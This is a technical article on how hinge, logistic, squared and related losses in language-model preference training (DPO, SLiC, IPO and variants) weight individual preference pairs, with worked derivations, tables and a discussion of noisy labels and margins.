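# Hinge and margin losses in preference learning, and which training pairs drive the updates

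## Preference pairs, margins and the basic losses

Preference learning is a late stage in the training of language models, in which a model learns from comparisons between responses. Each training example, called a preference pair, is a prompt with two responses. An annotator has marked one as better (the chosen response) and the other as worse (the rejected response). The loss function assigns a number to the model's current behaviour on a pair, and training adjusts the model to lower it. Hinge and logistic losses have different shapes, so they differ in how strongly each pair changes the model.

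In one pair from the helpfulness data that Anthropic released in 2022, a user asks for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. One response suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other mentions that people have put mayonnaise and mustard in patties, then claims that the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is its use as a weapon. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had three people judge each of 1,000 such pairs while software recorded which words they uncovered with the mouse. The record of one annotator judging this pair shows that they lingered on the line about the weapon and then chose the mayonnaise response.

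According to the label, training should make the mayonnaise answer more likely and the teriyaki answer less likely. A model that already handles cooking questions sensibly will probably prefer the teriyaki answer, so a loss that concentrates on pairs where the model disagrees with the label will produce a large update from this pair. This update is useful if the model is wrong, but harmful if the annotator mislabeled the pair.

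### From imitation to comparison

Training on pairs usually starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is plain imitation of good responses. A language model gives a response y to a prompt x a probability π(y | x), the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. SFT raises that probability by minimising

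L_SFT = −log π(y | x) = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

This formula doesn't include a response that the model should avoid. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists this missing negative signal among the main differences between SFT and training on preferences. In an early comparison, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) found that learning from preferences clearly beat imitation on tasks where responses fall on a scale of quality, such as summarization, but that the two methods differed little on tasks where responses simply pass or fail.

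The older way to use pairs goes through a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number r(x, y). Engineers usually make one by adding a small linear layer to a language model. To fit it they need an assumption that links the numbers to people's choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a hidden strength and makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference in strength:

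P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) is the logistic function. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The assumption leaves room for annotators' mistakes, though mainly where two responses are close in strength. It treats a careless click on a lopsided pair as a very rare event, and such clicks may be a good deal more common than that.

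Maximum likelihood then gives the reward model's loss, with y_c for the chosen and y_r for the rejected response:

L_RM = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)).

Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses with high rewards. A penalty of strength β keeps it close to the reference model, a frozen copy of the model before this training.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning problem has a known best solution, in which the probability of each response is its reference probability times exp(r/β), divided by a normalising sum Z(x) over all possible responses. Solving that equation for the reward gives r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it drops out of the Bradley-Terry difference.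 What remains is a score that the language model itself supplies. In direct preference optimization (DPO) the score of a response is β times the log-ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's:

s(x, y) = β log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

L_DPO = −log σ( s(x, y_c) − s(x, y_r) ).

The score is relative to the reference model, so a higher score does not necessarily mean a higher probability. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −50, and after some training the values are −57 and −52. With β = 0.1 the scores are 0.3 and −0.2, so the chosen response leads by 0.5, but the model is still about 150 times as likely to produce the rejected response. Values of −62 and −57 would give the same lead, although the chosen response would have become less likely than at the start, an effect known as likelihood displacement.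 At the first step of training, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so every pair has a lead of zero.

DPO is still in use. In *Lecture 6* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert names three models from late 2025 whose recipes include DPO or a close relative: Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 and Liquid AI's LFM2. He thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one. He also thinks the choice among its many variants matters far less than the base model and the data, which suggests that changing the loss alone would have modest effects.

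### The logistic loss and the hinge loss

Let z stand for the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. Since −log σ(z) equals log(1 + exp(−z)), the reward-model loss and the DPO loss are the same function of z:

logistic loss = log(1 + exp(−z))

hinge loss = max(0, 1 − z).

The logistic loss keeps falling as z grows but never reaches zero, while the hinge loss falls linearly until z = 1 and is zero from there on.

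| z | Logistic loss | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.13 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0 |

Training responds to the slope of these curves, whose size is the pair weight, and not to their height.

The hinge loss comes from the support vector machine, a classifier that Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik published in its standard form in 1995. The classifier separates two classes of points with a flat boundary, placed to leave a wide strip on either side. Points may fall inside the strip, but the hinge loss penalizes them. The loss is zero for a point on the correct side and outside the strip, and otherwise grows in proportion to how far the point is past its own class's edge of the strip. The best boundary is a weighted sum of training points, in which every point on the correct side and outside the strip has a weight of zero. The points with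 non-zero weights, called support vectors, lie on the edge of the strip, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary. Retraining on the support vectors alone gives the same boundary.

In preference learning, the difference between two responses takes the place of a data point, so the support vectors are pairs with z at or below 1. The guarantee about deletion holds for a score that is linear in the parameters, where the training problem has a single best answer. It does not hold for language models, because updating a neural network on one pair also shifts the scores of others. A pair at z = 1.2 can fall back to 0.8 and contribute to the loss again. For these models, "support vector" is therefore only an analogy for the pairs currently below the threshold.

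The threshold of 1 has no fixed meaning in DPO either, because β sets the scale of z. With β = 0.1, a pair reaches z = 1 once training has multiplied the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by about 22,000. With β = 0.5, a factor of about 7.4 is enough. Two experiments with the same hinge loss but different values of β can therefore get zero gradient from very different sets of pairs.

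### Three quantities called "margin"

The model margin is z, the lead the model currently gives the chosen response. It changes at every step of training. If it is negative, the pair is misranked.

The target margin is the lead at which the loss counts a pair as satisfied. In the hinge loss above it is 1. A logistic loss can have one too, if one subtracts a number m from the model margin:

log(1 + exp(−(z − m))).

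SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token, uses the same target margin for all pairs. Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024) list this margin separately in their notation as the "target reward margin" in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*. A pair exactly at its target has a hinge loss of zero and a logistic loss of 0.69.

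The rating gap is the difference between the quality ratings that people or a judge model gave the two responses, and training does not change it. A loss can convert it into a target margin, as Meta did for the reward model of Llama 2. In Lambert's example, ratings of 5 for the chosen response and 2 for the rejected one give m = 3. This conversion treats rating points as differences in log-odds. Under Bradley-Terry, a model margin of 3 means that 95% of judgments would favour the chosen response, but a three-point rating gap does not imply that rate.

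A rating gap can also be measured in more than one way. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) used two methods on the same responses. Annotators first rated each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale, then compared the two directly as slightly better, better or much better, with no option to call a tie. The two measures correlated at 0.90, but annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. In 7.4% of the samples, there was no overall preference although the ratings differed by at least a point. A target margin computed from the separate ratings would therefore be zero for many pairs on which people have a preference.

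### What makes a pair "hard"

The word "hard" has at least five meanings in this literature, and they pick out different pairs.

A pair can be hard because the model currently misranks it. This kind of difficulty depends on both the pair and the model, and it can change within a few training steps.

A pair can be hard because its rating gap is small. The guidelines of Wang and colleagues reserve "slightly better" for minor differences or matters of taste, with no difference in correctness. Labels on such pairs are less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They picked the same side in 73.9% of the cases they had first called "much better" and 58.6% of those they had called "slightly better". The sample is small, and because the scale also offered "about the same", some of the changed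 answers may have been ties rather than reversals. The researchers still considered the gap wide enough to leave the slight preferences out of their test set.

Held-out loss is a different measure, computed on a pair that the model did not see in training. A high value means that the model did not learn to predict this preference from the other pairs. The pair may require a rare skill, the model may be too small, or the label may be wrong, and the loss alone is not enough to tell which.

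Some work calls a pair hard when the two responses are nearly identical. The annotation prompt in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) directs a judge model to treat very similar responses as a weak preference. That is reasonable for two paraphrases of the same advice, but not for two solutions to an equation that differ in one minus sign, where the guidelines of Wang and colleagues call for "much better" because only one is correct. Similarity does not track annotators' hesitation very well either, as de Langis and colleagues found no correlation between how similar two responses were in meaning and how often people went back to re-read.

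Finally, a pair can look hard because its label is wrong. A model that learns correctly from the remaining data will fit such a pair worse and worse. Disagreement between annotators gives some idea of how common wrong labels are. On the raw judgments of Wang and colleagues, agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was only 0.489. It rose to 0.878 after they kept the three most similar judgments for each task, dropped the 10% of tasks on which even these lay far apart, and excluded the 22% of samples whose average was zero. Part of that rise was inevitable, since removing disagreements raises agreement. With filtering like this, curators have often removed many of the doubtful pairs before training starts.

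A pair can be hard by one measure and easy by another. The prompt in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* includes a request for a short poem about dogs. The chosen poem ends on a faithful friend, while the rejected one mentions midnight prowling and tiger eyes and is plainly about a cat, so the preference is clear. Yet both poems are fluent and similar in form, so a reward model that has mostly learned style could easily misrank them. In the beef-patty pair, by contrast, the two responses are nothing alike, but the label is doubtful. Both pairs could have the same negative model margin, and a loss that depends only on z would then treat them identically, even though the poem pair should produce a strong update and the beef-patty pair should produce none.

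### The tests

Experiments on these losses mostly report four measures. AlpacaEval 2 uses a judge model to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline. The result is usually reported as a length-controlled win rate, the share of comparisons the model wins after correcting for the judge's bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard uses the same kind of pairwise comparison on 500 demanding prompts from users of the Chatbot Arena website. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, and a judge model usually scores the answers from 1 to 10. Reward-model accuracy is the share of test pairs on which a reward model scores the chosen response above the rejected one.

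The common test set for accuracy is *RewardBench* (2024), with 2,985 items on chat, safety and reasoning. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder, and models score about 20 points lower on it on average. Accuracy depends only on the sign of z, so a loss doesn't improve accuracy by widening the gap on pairs already in the right order. The three chat tests don't use z. They grade newly generated answers, so the judge's biases can affect the results. Wang and colleagues found that the order of the two responses shifted their human annotators' preferences by about 5 percentage points, and they cite earlier figures of 25% to 75% for position bias in GPT-4 and Claude as judges.

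## Derivation of the weight each loss gives a pair

At each training step, the optimiser computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in parameter space along which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters θ a small distance the opposite way. Hinge, logistic and squared losses depend on the parameters only through the model margin z. The chain rule therefore splits a pair's gradient into two factors:

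∇L = ℓ′(z) ∇z = −w(z) ∇z, where w(z) = −ℓ′(z).

Here ℓ is the loss as a function of z, and w(z) is the pair weight. A step on this pair moves the parameters along w(z)∇z. The gradient ∇z points toward a wider lead for the chosen response, and the weight scales the movement. In DPO,

∇z = β ( ∇log π_θ(y_c | x) − ∇log π_θ(y_r | x) ).

The reference model's probabilities don't appear in ∇z, because they are constants. They still affect z and therefore the weight. For a reward model, ∇z is ∇r(x, y_c) − ∇r(x, y_r).

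### The weights

For the logistic loss, the derivative of log(1 + exp(−z)) is −exp(−z)/(1 + exp(−z)), so the weight is σ(−z). Under Bradley-Terry, this is the probability that the rejected response would win the comparison. If the model gives the label a probability of 0.95, the pair has a weight of 0.05. A target margin m shifts the curve right by m, so the weight becomes σ(m − z). The hinge loss has a slope of −1 up to its target and 0 beyond it, so a pair has a weight of 1 until it reaches the target and 0 after that.

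*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) puts several methods into this form. DPO uses the logistic loss, SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) the hinge loss, and IPO (identity preference optimization) the squared loss (z − 1)². The paper also lists classification losses that no preference-training method used at the time, including the squared hinge loss and the Savage loss, which was designed to resist outliers.

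| Loss | Formula | Weight w(z) |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | 1 below z = 1, then 0 |
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−z)) | σ(−z) |
| Logistic with target m | log(1 + exp(−(z − m))) | σ(m − z) |
| Squared | (z − 1)² | 2(1 − z) |
| Squared hinge | max(0, 1 − z)² | 2(1 − z) below z = 1, then 0 |
| Savage | 1/(1 + exp(z))² | 2σ(−z)²σ(z) |

This example uses four pairs, with margins of −2, 0, 0.9 and 3. The model misranks the pair at −2 and scores both responses equally in the pair at 0. The pair at 0.9 is just short of the hinge target, and the pair at 3 is well past it. The next table gives each pair's weight, with its share of the total in brackets.

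| Loss | z = −2 | z = 0 | z = 0.9 | z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 (33%) | 1 (33%) | 1 (33%) | 0 (0%) |
| Logistic | 0.88 (51%) | 0.50 (29%) | 0.29 (17%) | 0.05 (3%) |
| Logistic, m = 1 | 0.95 (41%) | 0.73 (31%) | 0.52 (23%) | 0.12 (5%) |
| Squared | 6 | 2 | 0.2 | −4 |
| Squared hinge | 6 (73%) | 2 (24%) | 0.2 (2%) | 0 (0%) |
| Savage | 0.18 (33%) | 0.25 (45%) | 0.12 (21%) | 0.004 (1%) |

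The hinge loss drops the pair at 3 and gives the other three identical weights, so its reputation for concentrating on hard examples is only half right. A pair at −20 would get the same weight as the one at 0.9. In this example, the logistic loss gives the hardest pair about three times the weight of the pair at 0.9. Its weight can't exceed 1, however, so it also flattens out for badly misranked pairs, rising only from 0.95 at z = −3 to practically 1 at z = −10.

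The squared loss differs in that its weight changes sign at the target. The weight of −4 on the pair at 3 means that the update narrows that pair's lead, twice as strongly as it widens the lead of the pair at 0. Part of IPO's update thus comes from pairs the model already ranks correctly. This limits how far any lead can grow, whereas the logistic weight stays positive at every margin. The table omits shares of a total for the squared loss because they make little sense when weights have mixed signs.

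When every pair in a batch is below the target, the hinge loss is linear in z for all of them. The update then raises the log-probabilities of all chosen responses and lowers those of all rejected ones at the same rate, whatever the margins. Rafailov and colleagues warn that a version of DPO without its weight can make a language model degenerate. A hinge loss makes this same unweighted update until pairs start to reach the target, and nothing else in the loss limits it.

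Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power*, consider the equal weights a defect. They study classifiers trained to rank positive examples above negative ones, where every positive in a batch forms a pair with every negative. If all these pairs are below the target, the hinge update depends only on the average gradients of the positives and of the negatives. When that average direction does little to correct the worst errors, the update has no other term that does. The squared hinge adds a term that depends on how severe each error is, and it still gives no weight to pairs that meet the target. Among the losses they compare, which also include the logistic, exponential, squared and plain hinge losses, only the squared hinge does both. They report supporting results on eight image tasks and eight language tasks.

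It is unclear how far this applies to preference data. Part of their theory concerns the noise that arises when each example appears in many pairs of a batch, while a preference batch usually contains separate prompts with one pair each. Their labels are also class memberships, which tend to be more reliable than an annotator's choice between two answers. If the pair at −2 were the beef-patty pair from the previous section, the squared hinge would give 73% of the total weight to a pair that is probably mislabelled. The Savage loss would give that pair less weight than the pair at 0, because its weight peaks at z ≈ −0.7 and falls again for worse errors. But this also means that a model that is badly wrong about a correctly labelled pair will learn slowly from it.

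It is also possible to combine a hard cut-off with graded weights. *SLIME* (2026) multiplies a hinge on the difference Δ between the two log-probabilities by a sigmoid gate:

max(0, m_h − Δ) · σ(−κ(Δ − m_s)).

The loss is zero once Δ reaches the hard margin m_h. Below m_h, the product rule gives a weight of g + κ(m_h − Δ)g(1 − g), where g is the value of the gate. With m_h = 1, m_s = 0 and κ = 1, pairs with Δ of −2, 0, 0.9 and 3 would get weights of 1.20, 0.75, 0.31 and 0. These weights are close to those of a logistic loss set to zero from m_h upward, with some extra weight on moderately misranked pairs.

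### Changing the target and changing β

A constant target margin makes a logistic loss less selective, as the table shows. With m = 1, the share of the total weight falls from 51% to 41% for the pair at −2 and rises from 3% to 5% for the pair at 3. The weight of the pair at −2 was already near its maximum, so the target margin mostly raises the weights of pairs with larger margins. With m = 3, the four shares would be 30%, 29%, 27% and 15%. As m grows without limit, all weights approach 1 and the shares become equal.

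For the hinge loss, a larger target enlarges the active set, the pairs with non-zero weight. A target of 5 would make all four pairs active, again with equal weights. In both losses, a higher constant target spreads the update over more pairs, and training continues longer on pairs the model already ranks correctly.

Raising β makes the pairs' weights more unequal. Let z = βh, where h is the lead in log-ratio units before scaling. Differentiating the loss with respect to h gives a weight of βσ(−βh). *Can Molecular Foundation Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) derives this form for the same loss on models of molecules and notes that it never exceeds β. If the four margins above came from β = 0.1, the underlying leads are −20, 0, 9 and 30. Doubling β to 0.2 doubles every z, and the shares of the total weight become 60%, 31%, 9% and 0.2%. At β = 0.5, the pairs at −20 and 0 together have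 99% of the total weight.

This calculation holds the leads fixed. A real run with a different β would reach different leads, since a higher β also makes each unit of log-ratio count for more. The direction of the effect is still useful when comparing experiments. Increasing β and increasing the target margin have opposite effects on how evenly the loss spreads its weight across pairs, even though both sound like demanding more separation.

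### Raw and reference-adjusted hinge losses

The name SLiC covers two losses that select different pairs. Let d_θ be the log-probability gap in the model being trained, and d_ref the same gap in the reference model:

d_θ = log π_θ(y_c | x) − log π_θ(y_r | x), and so z = β(d_θ − d_ref).

*SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) applies the hinge to the raw gap, as max(0, δ − d_θ) with δ = 1. A pair has zero hinge weight once the chosen response is at least e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one. To keep the model near its starting point, the loss also includes a cross-entropy term that trains the model to imitate a good response. A prompt whose pair has zero hinge weight can therefore still change the model through the cross-entropy term.

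Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, compared a raw hinge, max(0, 1 − γd_θ), with an adjusted one that subtracts the reference gap:

max(0, 1 − γ(d_θ − d_ref)).

They removed the imitation term because it had not improved results significantly. Their default of γ = 0.05 sets the target at 1/γ = 20 units of log-probability, where the chosen response is about 485 million times as likely as the rejected one. This is less extreme than it sounds for a long response, because the gap adds up over all its tokens. Still, the raw hinge drops far fewer pairs with this target than in the other paper, where the target is 1. The summary by Tang and colleagues uses the reference-adjusted form for SLiC, so it doesn't describe the original loss.

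With the raw hinge and δ = 1, a pair whose chosen and rejected responses have reference log-probabilities of −60 and −50 (d_ref = −10) is active from the start, while a pair with −50 and −60 (d_ref = 10) contributes nothing. Which pairs are active at the start therefore depends on the probabilities the starting model assigns to the responses. It also depends on length, because every extra token lowers a response's log-probability. Pairs with a long chosen response and a short rejected one are more likely to be active, whether or not they are otherwise difficult.

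With the adjusted hinge, both pairs start at z = 0 with a weight of 1. If β = 0.1, each pair leaves the active set once its gap has grown by 10, from −10 to 0 for one pair and from 10 to 20 for the other. Whether a pair is active depends on how much its gap has grown during training, so every pair is active at the first step.

The same is true of DPO. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) writes out the first update. Every pair has a weight of ½, so the update is β/2 times the average difference between the chosen and rejected gradients. A short run with small margins may never move far from these equal weights. If most pairs end between z = 0 and z = 0.5, their weights lie between 0.50 and 0.38, and the loss has hardly distinguished between them. DPO focuses on misranked pairs only once the margins have spread out.

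### The reference gap as a target margin

Since z = β(d_θ − d_ref), a DPO pair has a positive margin as soon as d_θ exceeds d_ref. In terms of the raw gap, the reference model has set a separate target for each pair. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, make this precise. As β grows, the DPO loss divided by β approaches a hinge on the raw gap:

L_DPO / β → max(0, d_ref − d_θ).

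The target is negative whenever the reference model assigns the rejected response a higher probability. The pair with d_ref = −10 is the DPO example from the previous section. At d_θ = −5 it has passed its target, although the rejected response is still far more likely. Under the adjusted hinge with β = 0.5, this pair would have zero weight for d_θ ≥ −8. Knowing that a pair is "satisfied" under one of these losses is therefore not enough to tell which response the model is more likely to produce.

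Yang and colleagues argue that DPO can get stuck in this region because the gradient fades. They are right that the weight falls as the gap closes. When the two responses become equally likely, z = −βd_ref, so with β = 0.1 the weight is 0.27 if d_ref was −10, but only 0.007 if it was −50. They also claim that the gradient is small whenever the reference gap is very negative, but this is false at the start of training, when every pair has a weight of ½. The weight then falls gradually, by an amount that depends on β times the size of the initial error.

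Yang and colleagues' broader conclusion, that DPO and reinforcement learning have different objectives when the reference model is wrong enough, is harder to accept. If preferences follow Bradley-Terry with a true reward difference Δr and data are unlimited, the DPO loss is lowest at z = Δr, which means d_θ = d_ref + Δr/β. Reinforcement learning with the same β and a correct reward model is optimal at the same gap, and Yang and colleagues note that it too can leave the rejected response more probable than the preferred one. They do show that a penalty for leaving the reference model can preserve that model's mistakes.

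The proposed remedy adds a margin inside the logistic function. One version uses a smooth approximation to β max(0, k − d_ref), where k is the smallest acceptable gap. This raises the target from d_ref to the larger of d_ref and k. With β = 0.1 and k = 1, the pair with d_ref = −10 starts with a weight of 0.75 and the pair with d_ref = 10 with about 0.50, so misranked pairs get more weight from the first step. Another version, whose margin grows when the reference model gives both responses low probability, reached a length-controlled win rate of 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, against 25.1% for DPO and 25.9% for SimPO, which has a constant target margin. These differences are too small to show that negative targets were limiting DPO's performance.

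Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, reaches a similar reading by giving the reference term its own strength, so that the quantity inside the loss is βd_θ − γd_ref. With a hinge on this quantity, he observes, a large γ leaves little to learn on pairs the reference model gets wrong and requires ever wider leads on pairs it gets right. His hinge has no constant 1, so with γ = β every pair starts with zero loss. DPO's logistic loss starts at log 2 ≈ 0.69 with a weight of ½, not close to zero as he suggests.

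His separation of β and γ still helps show what the standard choice does. When training starts from the reference model with the logistic loss and β = 0.1, the initial weights are as follows.

| Reference strength | Pair with d_ref = −10 | Pair with d_ref = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| γ = 0.1 (DPO) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| γ = 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

When the loss has no reference term, the update gives more weight to pairs that the starting model misranks. Setting γ above β shifts the weight towards pairs the model already ranks correctly. DPO lies between these cases and gives neither kind of pair extra weight.

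### Additive margins and multiplicative weights

Adding a target margin m that varies from pair to pair gives each pair a weight of σ(m − z). Multiplying a pair's loss by a factor c instead gives a weight of cσ(−z). These methods have different effects, although papers describe both as emphasising important pairs. The difference is clearest with the hinge loss, where an additive margin changes which pairs are active but keeps their weights at 1, while a multiplicative factor changes the weights of the active pairs but not which pairs are active.

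With the logistic loss, an additive margin raises weights by the smallest proportion for the pairs the model gets most wrong. Adding m = 1 raises the weight of the pair at −2 by 8%, from 0.88 to 0.95, but multiplies the weight of the pair at 3 by 2.5. Multiplying the loss by c = 2 doubles both weights.

*Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) gives an example in which each response is a candidate solution with a numerical reward. In one pair, the better solution's reward is 10 points higher, and the model gives the correct order a probability of 50%. In another, the better solution's reward is only 0.01 points higher, and the model gives the correct order a probability of 8%. The logistic weights are 0.50 and 0.92, so the nearly meaningless preference gets almost twice the weight of the important one.

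Using the reward gap as an additive margin would change these weights to 1.00 and 0.92. This puts the pairs in the right order, but their weights remain almost equal because no weight can exceed 1. Multiplying each loss by its reward gap would give weights of 5.0 and 0.009, a ratio of more than 500. The paper therefore chooses a multiplicative weight that depends on the gap. This makes sense when a program computes the reward exactly. If the ratings come from people or a judge model, multiplying by the gap would amplify rating errors. An additive margin limits their effect because it keeps each weight at or below 1.

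Both designs exist for language models. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) adds a margin that depends on how strongly one response beats the other. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) multiplies each pair's loss by a weight based on a reward model's margin. This weight changes both the pair's priority and the language model's best margin. Averaged over the labels the reward model would predict, the loss is lowest when the language model's margin equals the reward model's margin times an adjustable factor. The weight must depend on the label to have this effect, because a weight that was the same for either label would scale both terms of the average equally and leave the best margin unchanged.

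Multiplying the margin by c amounts to giving the pair its own β, and the pair's weight becomes cσ(−cz). For c = 2, the four pairs of the worked example get weights of 1.96, 1.00, 0.28 and 0.005, compared with 1.76, 1.00, 0.58 and 0.09 if c multiplies the loss. The misranked pair gains somewhat more weight from scaling the margin, and the satisfied pair ends up with less weight than it has without scaling, even though c is above 1.

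Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, breaks preference losses into terms added to the margin, factors that multiply it and the function applied at the end. Ten of the 33 methods he analyses, including DPO, reduce to the same form. He treats two objectives as equivalent if the same ranking is best under both, and notes that equivalent objectives can still produce gradients of different sizes. Two losses that are equivalent in this sense may therefore emphasise different pairs during training.

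### What the weight leaves out

A pair contributes w(z)∇z to an update. The examples so far have compared only w, but the size and direction of ∇z can matter just as much.

Cai and colleagues illustrate this with the programming task of returning the largest element of a list. The chosen response, `max(xs)`, is paired with each of three rejected responses: `min(xs)`; `max(0, max(xs))`, which fails only when all the numbers are negative; and text unrelated to the task. They describe each response with two numbers, one for choosing the maximum rather than the minimum and one for the faulty lower bound of zero. All three pairs start with a weight of ½. Up to a common factor, their updates are (1, 0) for `min(xs)`, (0, −½) for the faulty bound and (½, 0) for the unrelated text. The update toward selecting the maximum is therefore twice as large with `min(xs)` as with the unrelated text. The pair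 with the faulty bound gives no update in that direction, because both of its responses select the maximum, but it does push the model away from adding the bound.

Gradient sizes differ in real models too. For a 14-billion-parameter student, Cai and colleagues measured the average per-token gradient of the rejected responses in the final layer before preference training. It was 1.8 times as large when a 0.5-billion-parameter model had written the responses as when the student had. All pairs had equal weight at that point, so the loss function can't account for the difference. Larger gradients did not always lead to a better student. The student had first learned to imitate a stronger model's answers. Rejected responses that the 14-billion-parameter model wrote before this step had gradients in the same range as responses from some smaller models, but trained a weaker student.

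One likely reason the size of ∇z varies between pairs is that it is a difference between two gradients, each a sum over tokens, and some of the terms can cancel. If two responses begin with the same words, the terms for those words cancel exactly. Later terms may partly cancel if the continuations are similar. Two solutions that differ in a single minus sign can therefore have a large weight and still produce a small update, while two long, unrelated answers at the same margin may produce a large one.

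Satisfied pairs also reduce the effective batch size, the number of pairs that contribute to an update. Zhao and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both trained on batches of 32. If 24 of those pairs have passed the hinge target, only 8 contribute, and averaging the loss over all 32 makes the gradient a quarter of the average over those 8. Optimisers such as Adafactor, which Liu and colleagues used, can partly compensate because they rescale updates by the recent size of the gradients. Rescaling cannot recover information from the other 24 pairs, and the random error in an average over 8 independent pairs is twice that in an average over 32.

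The logistic loss has no sharp cut-off, but a standard formula from survey statistics, (Σw)²/Σw², gives a comparable count. Suppose the 24 satisfied pairs are at z = 3 and the other 8 are at z = 0. The logistic weights are then equivalent to about 13 equally weighted pairs, compared with 8 for the hinge. The easy pairs still have 22% of the total logistic weight because there are so many of them. Which loss uses more of the batch depends on the margins. In the four-pair example, the logistic count is 2.7, lower than the hinge count of 3, because the logistic loss puts half its weight on one pair.

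A smaller active set also gives wrong labels more influence. Suppose 2 of the 32 labels are wrong and the model ranks those pairs correctly, against their labels, with z = −2. Of the other pairs, 6 have z = 0 and 24 have z = 3. The wrong labels make up 6% of the batch but 25% of the total hinge weight. Their share is 30% with the logistic loss, because the extra weight it gives misranked pairs more than offsets the weight it gives the 24 easy ones.

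## Theory of how margins and probabilities change over training

The pair weights in the previous section describe a single update. Over thousands of updates, they determine which pairs influence the final model, how far the margins grow and whether the chosen responses become more likely. The theoretical argument for favoring hard pairs concerns the solution at the end of training, which is the one a support vector machine reaches.

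### Pairs nearest the boundary

Suppose the score is linear in the parameters. Each pair then has a model margin z = θ · d, where d is the chosen response's feature vector minus the rejected one's. If some θ ranks every pair correctly, the data are separable. The maximum-margin solution is the shortest θ that brings every pair to its target:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to θ · dᵢ ≥ 1 for every pair i.

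As in any support vector machine, the solution is a weighted sum, θ = Σ αᵢdᵢ, where αᵢ = 0 for pairs whose margin exceeds the target.

For three pairs with feature differences A = (1, 1), B = (1, −1) and C = (3, 1), the max-margin solution is θ = (1, 0), which is half of A plus half of B. The margins are 1, 1 and 3. Deleting C or tripling its features leaves θ unchanged, but moving A to (0.5, 1) shifts θ to about (1.33, 0.33). On data like these, labeling more pairs like C wastes effort, and a curator should look for pairs like A and B.

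The logistic loss leads to a similar boundary on separable data, as Tang and colleagues note, but the scores keep growing. As they grow, the nearest pairs come to dominate the gradient. At θ = (1, 0), the weight of A is about 6 times that of C. At θ = (10, 0), it is about 485 million times as large. The same pairs therefore matter in the end under both losses, but only after long training with the logistic loss.

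### Noisy labels

Now add a pair D that is like C but has the wrong label, so its feature difference is (−3, −1). No θ can bring both C and D to the target. The usual remedy is to allow violations at a price K:

minimise ½‖θ‖² + K Σ max(0, 1 − θ · dᵢ).

Every pair whose margin is below its target now enters the solution with the largest possible coefficient, αᵢ = K. With K = 1, the solution for the four pairs is θ = (0.5, −0.5). The margin of A has dropped from 1 to 0, so a single wrong label has turned a correctly ranked pair into a tie. C previously had no effect on the solution, but it now has a coefficient of 0.5 because it offsets D, and all four pairs are support vectors.

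More data does not solve this. When annotators disagree about a comparison, the dataset contains both orders, one with margin z and the other with −z. They can't both reach 1, so at least one is a support vector whatever the model learns. As the model learns to rank pairs correctly, mislabeled pairs stay in the active set while other pairs leave it. The mislabeled share therefore grows, as in the batch of 32 in the previous section. The pairs nearest the boundary are the most informative only if their labels are right.

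Disagreement also exposes a cost of the hinge loss. Suppose a fraction p of annotators prefer response A to response B, and let z be A's lead. For z between −1 and 1, the average hinge loss is

p(1 − z) + (1 − p)(1 + z) = 1 + (1 − 2p)z.

This line slopes down whenever p exceeds one half, so the best margin is 1 whether 51% or 99% of annotators prefer A. The same calculation gives these best margins for the other losses.

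| Share preferring A | Hinge | Logistic | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 75% | 1 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 1 | 4.60 | 0.98 |
| 100% | 1 or more | no limit | 1 |

All three losses recover which response most people prefer, but only the logistic and squared losses also recover how strong the preference is. The calculation treats each comparison separately, but a model with one score per response cannot give every pair among three ranked responses a margin of exactly 1, so the margins in a real dataset would vary somewhat.

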